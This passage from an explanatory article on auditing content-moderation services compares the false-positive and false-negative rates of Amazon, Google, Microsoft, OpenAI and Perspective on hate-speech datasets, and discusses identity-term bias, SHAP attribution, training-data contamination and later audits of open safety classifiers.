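All four models in the 2026 identity-swap study come from Chinese companies, and the researchers used only one basic prompt, with and without the definition. Models from other developers also score highly on HateCheck. In Paschalides and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 (the plain average of its F1 scores for hateful and other texts) of 97.6, which corresponds to roughly 80 errors in 3,728 cases. Hy4's gap for women amounts to only about 27 missed sentences, so GPT-6 Sol could have a gap of the same size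 that its score doesn't reveal.

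## Audits of commercial moderation services

Many websites send their comments to a commercial moderation service instead of training a classifier. Outside researchers can usually test these services only by sending text and reading the scores. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation endpoint and Perspective. They ran the main tests in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them that summer.

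The texts came from four public data sets. Civil Comments contains long comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short posts from Twitter and Gab. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which belittles a group without slurs. One ToxiGen sentence links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The team describes all four sets as half hateful and half harmless.

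Each cell gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, in percent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | unclear |
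| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

(OpenAI's published error rates on ToxiGen imply an accuracy of about 81%, but its published accuracy is 70.3%.)

Perspective's accuracy would be 98.8% on the harmless half of ToxiGen alone, but it missed three quarters of the hateful half. On Civil Comments, Google's moderation service caught nearly all the hateful comments but flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

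### Results by group

The most extreme result for any group was Google's false positive rate on ToxiGen, which reached 99% for sentences about Jewish people and for sentences about disabled people. Google flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

For the other groups, the team describes the pattern of errors but publishes few rates. The services tended to flag too much harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Most of them missed a lot of hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's service also missed much of the hate against Asian and Latino people.

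The published group scores are pinned AUCs. The weakness Borkan and colleagues found in this measure matters less here because the team balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group. But pinned AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show which kind of error a service makes in use. OpenAI's pinned AUC on ToxiGen was 93% for disabled people, its highest for any group. If the service still missed much of the hate against them, its threshold was probably the cause, since it ranked those sentences well.

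The team also swapped identity words within sentences, using 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. Some swaps, such as "latino" to "white man" and "arabic" to "christian", changed more than one thing, so the results for those words are harder to interpret.

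### Which words raise the score

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to see which words contributed to errors. Like Kennedy and colleagues' method, SHAP hides words and measures how the score changes. Suppose a service gives "gay wedding" a score of 0.6. With "wedding" hidden the score is 0.5, with "gay" hidden it is 0.1, and with both hidden it is also 0.1. "Gay" adds 0.4 when "wedding" is hidden and 0.5 when it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. By the same calculation, "wedding" contributes 0.05. The two contributions add up to the whole difference between 0.6 and 0.1.

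For a text of *n* words, the contribution of word *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ*ₛ* [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *f* is the service's score, and *S* is each set of other words that could be left visible. The factor in front makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the words could be revealed. A 20-word post has about a million combinations of hidden and visible words, so SHAP estimates the average from a small share of them. Even so, analyzing only the misclassified sentences in ToxiGen and HateXplain took more than a million queries.

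The team merged similar words, such as "woman" and "women", and averaged their contributions. "Gay", "muslim", "chinese" and "christians" were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, and "jews" was among the top five on HateXplain. "Gay" was also in the top five on HateXplain for Google, Microsoft and Perspective. Twenty-six of Google's top 50 words were identity terms. The lists also contain noise, such as "are" in Perspective's top five on ToxiGen, probably because Perspective made only about 47 false positives there.

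An error rate can't show whether a group's name causes the false positives, but attribution can help identify which words to examine. For example, Google's service did badly on texts about Muslims, but swapping words such as "Muslim" for "Christian" changed its scores less than the auditors expected. They suggest that other words in those texts may have caused the false positives.

Attribution can't prove that an identity term caused a false positive rate. The team analyzed only errors, so the results don't show whether "gay" raises scores just as much in sentences that the services correctly passed. The team also hid words by replacing them with a mask marker, which makes the text unnatural, and a commercial service may react to the marker in unknown ways. Attribution also can't explain why a word has an effect. The cause could be the training data, the labels or a rule added by the provider.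 The swap test is stronger evidence because it compares complete sentences, but both methods suggest that "gay" raises scores.

### Counter-speech and implicit hate

Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 missed hateful texts, along with the word contributions. Counter-speech, which criticizes or opposes someone else's hateful statement, made up 6% to 9% of the false positives, depending on the service. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft). Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the missed texts. In another 8% to 15%, the writer referred to the group by a word or paraphrase that the service apparently didn't recognize.

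These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates. A service could flag all the counter-speech it receives, and counter-speech could still make up a small share of its errors if the data sets contain little of it. HateCheck is better suited to measuring how often a service flags counter-speech, because its non-hateful cases include a known number of such sentences.

The false negative rates are clearer evidence about implicit hate. The four services with usable figures missed 36% to 75% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, compared with 2% to 28% in Civil Comments. In ToxiGen, words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful sentences.

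Some of the errors may be mistakes in the labels. The two readers judged 2% to 13% of the false positives to be hateful, and 7% to 12% of the missed texts to be harmless. They were unsure about a further 9% to 18%, but this category also includes texts where they couldn't tell why the service had failed.

### Test sets that a service may have seen

Kennedy and colleagues knew that newspaper articles were out-of-domain for their classifiers because they had chosen the training data. Outsiders can't be sure which texts are out-of-domain for a commercial service. The audit team compared the providers' documentation and found that only Perspective's discussed where the training data came from. All four test sets were public by 2022, and OpenAI and Google dated their models to 2023, so those models could have been trained on the test sets. The other providers gave no date.

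Civil Comments appears to be an in-domain test for Perspective, since Jigsaw ran a public competition on about two million of these comments. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw reports for held-out data, but 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three sets.

Amazon's AUC followed a similar pattern, with 97% on Civil Comments and 73% to 79% elsewhere. In *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier report on the audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) inferred that Amazon had probably trained on Civil Comments. This is plausible but unproven, since Amazon could have used similar comments from another source. The test comments may also have been easy, because the team kept only those on which all annotators agreed. However, Microsoft and OpenAI scored only 82% and 87% on the same comments.

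Hate speech benchmarks appear in the training data of other classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, is trained on data from three of Jigsaw's public competitions. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) report in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that a toxicity filter for Dolma, a collection of language-model training text, was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that OpenAI's moderation model was trained on a mix of public data sets and text from OpenAI's users. It is unknown whether the versions tested in 2024 were trained on these particular test texts.

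*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about closed language models in general. It distinguishes text contamination, where a model's training data includes the test posts without their labels, from text-label contamination, where it includes both. Google's service used PaLM 2, a language model whose training data could have included some of the posts from the web without the annotators' labels.

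A moderation service may also have been trained on template sentences. Early versions of OpenAI's model confidently classified "black women." as hateful. Markov and colleagues responded by adding 69,000 synthetic training examples, built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". These sentences were labeled hateful if the subject was a group's name and safe if it was an object such as "black blanket". The model's average area under the precision-recall curve for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

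These training sentences resemble the templates on which OpenAI's service later appeared least biased. The service also did well in the swap test on HateXplain posts, so it probably learned more than the templates' format. But its template result alone is weak evidence of how it classifies unfamiliar text.

Training on the labeled test texts usually raises a service's score, so a poor score is more informative to an auditor than a good one. A service that wrongly flags texts it was trained on has a real problem, provided the labels are right, but a low false positive rate on those texts may not carry over to new ones. Training on a benchmark can also teach a model the bias. For example, 85% of the HateXplain sentences that the team used for its swap test are labeled hateful, and all of them contain neutral identity terms.

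### Different definitions and unknown thresholds

An apparent error can also arise because a service and a data set define hate differently. Perspective scores toxicity, so it may correctly flag an insult that is labeled harmless in a hate speech data set. Amazon's and Microsoft's documentation did not explain how their models define hate speech. OpenAI's 2022 definition excludes neutral statements about groups, as well as hateful statements quoted in order to comment on them. If that definition still applied in 2024, OpenAI's service flagged some counter-speech that was harmless under OpenAI's own policy.

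HateXplain labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal, so results on it depend on how a study counts the offensive posts. Paschalides and colleagues counted them as non-hateful. In the part of the set they used, 31% of posts are hateful and 28% offensive. The auditors probably counted offensive posts as hateful, because the audit's accuracies and error rates for all five services are consistent only if about 59% of the posts counted as hateful, which is the sum of those two shares, even though the set is described as balanced. If so, a service that passed a merely offensive post would be marked wrong in the audit but right by Paschalides and colleagues.

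An audit's results also depend on the auditor's settings. For each service, Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched the data set and used the highest score among them. Google offers 16 categories, including "Religion & belief" and "Health". If an audit included these two, a harmless sentence about Jewish or disabled people could be flagged just because of its subject. The team doesn't specify which categories it used for each test, but says Google's false positive rate stayed high in several configurations.

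The team states a threshold of 0.5 for the SHAP analysis but gives none for the main error rates. On ToxiGen, Google's accuracy was slightly higher than Perspective's (62.7% against 61.6%), but its AUC was much lower (65% against 83%). Perspective was therefore much better at separating hateful from harmless sentences, and its lower accuracy was probably due to its threshold.

### Changes since 2024 and newer audits

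The results apply to the services as they were in 2024. Perspective is about to close, and Jigsaw isn't offering customers direct help in moving to another service. To preserve some evidence of how Perspective scored text, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. Researchers can use this archive to recalculate error rates at any threshold, but after the closure they won't be able to score new sentences with words swapped or run SHAP.

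OpenAI's endpoint is still free, but the model name customers use always refers to the latest version, so the underlying model can change. Such changes can alter conclusions. When other researchers rescored a set of texts with a later version of Perspective, the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed.

In 2026, Stranisci and colleagues audited three openly available safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. They used sentences from web pages that at least one of four older filters had flagged. All three flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people.

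| Classifier | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Most of the sentences have no correct label, so these aren't false positive rates. A simple list of sexual words also flagged more of the transgender mentions (76.8% against 48.5%), so some of the gap may come from sexual content in the sentences.

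Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the classifiers flagged. They were deciding whether to remove text from a language model's training data, not whether it broke a classifier's rules. The sample also contained extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the percentage doesn't apply to web text in general.

Regular audits would be more practical if they needed fewer queries. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two stand-in models that match the scores received so far, one with the largest possible AUC gap between two groups and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats this until their estimates of the gap are close.

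On Civil Comments, this method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for stratified random sampling. The researchers had deliberately biased the classifier they tested, and its gap was large, about 0.14, so the reduction in queries could be smaller for a commercial moderation service. The method also needs texts with correct labels and known groups, and the auditor can't use it to find out whether the provider has already trained on those texts.
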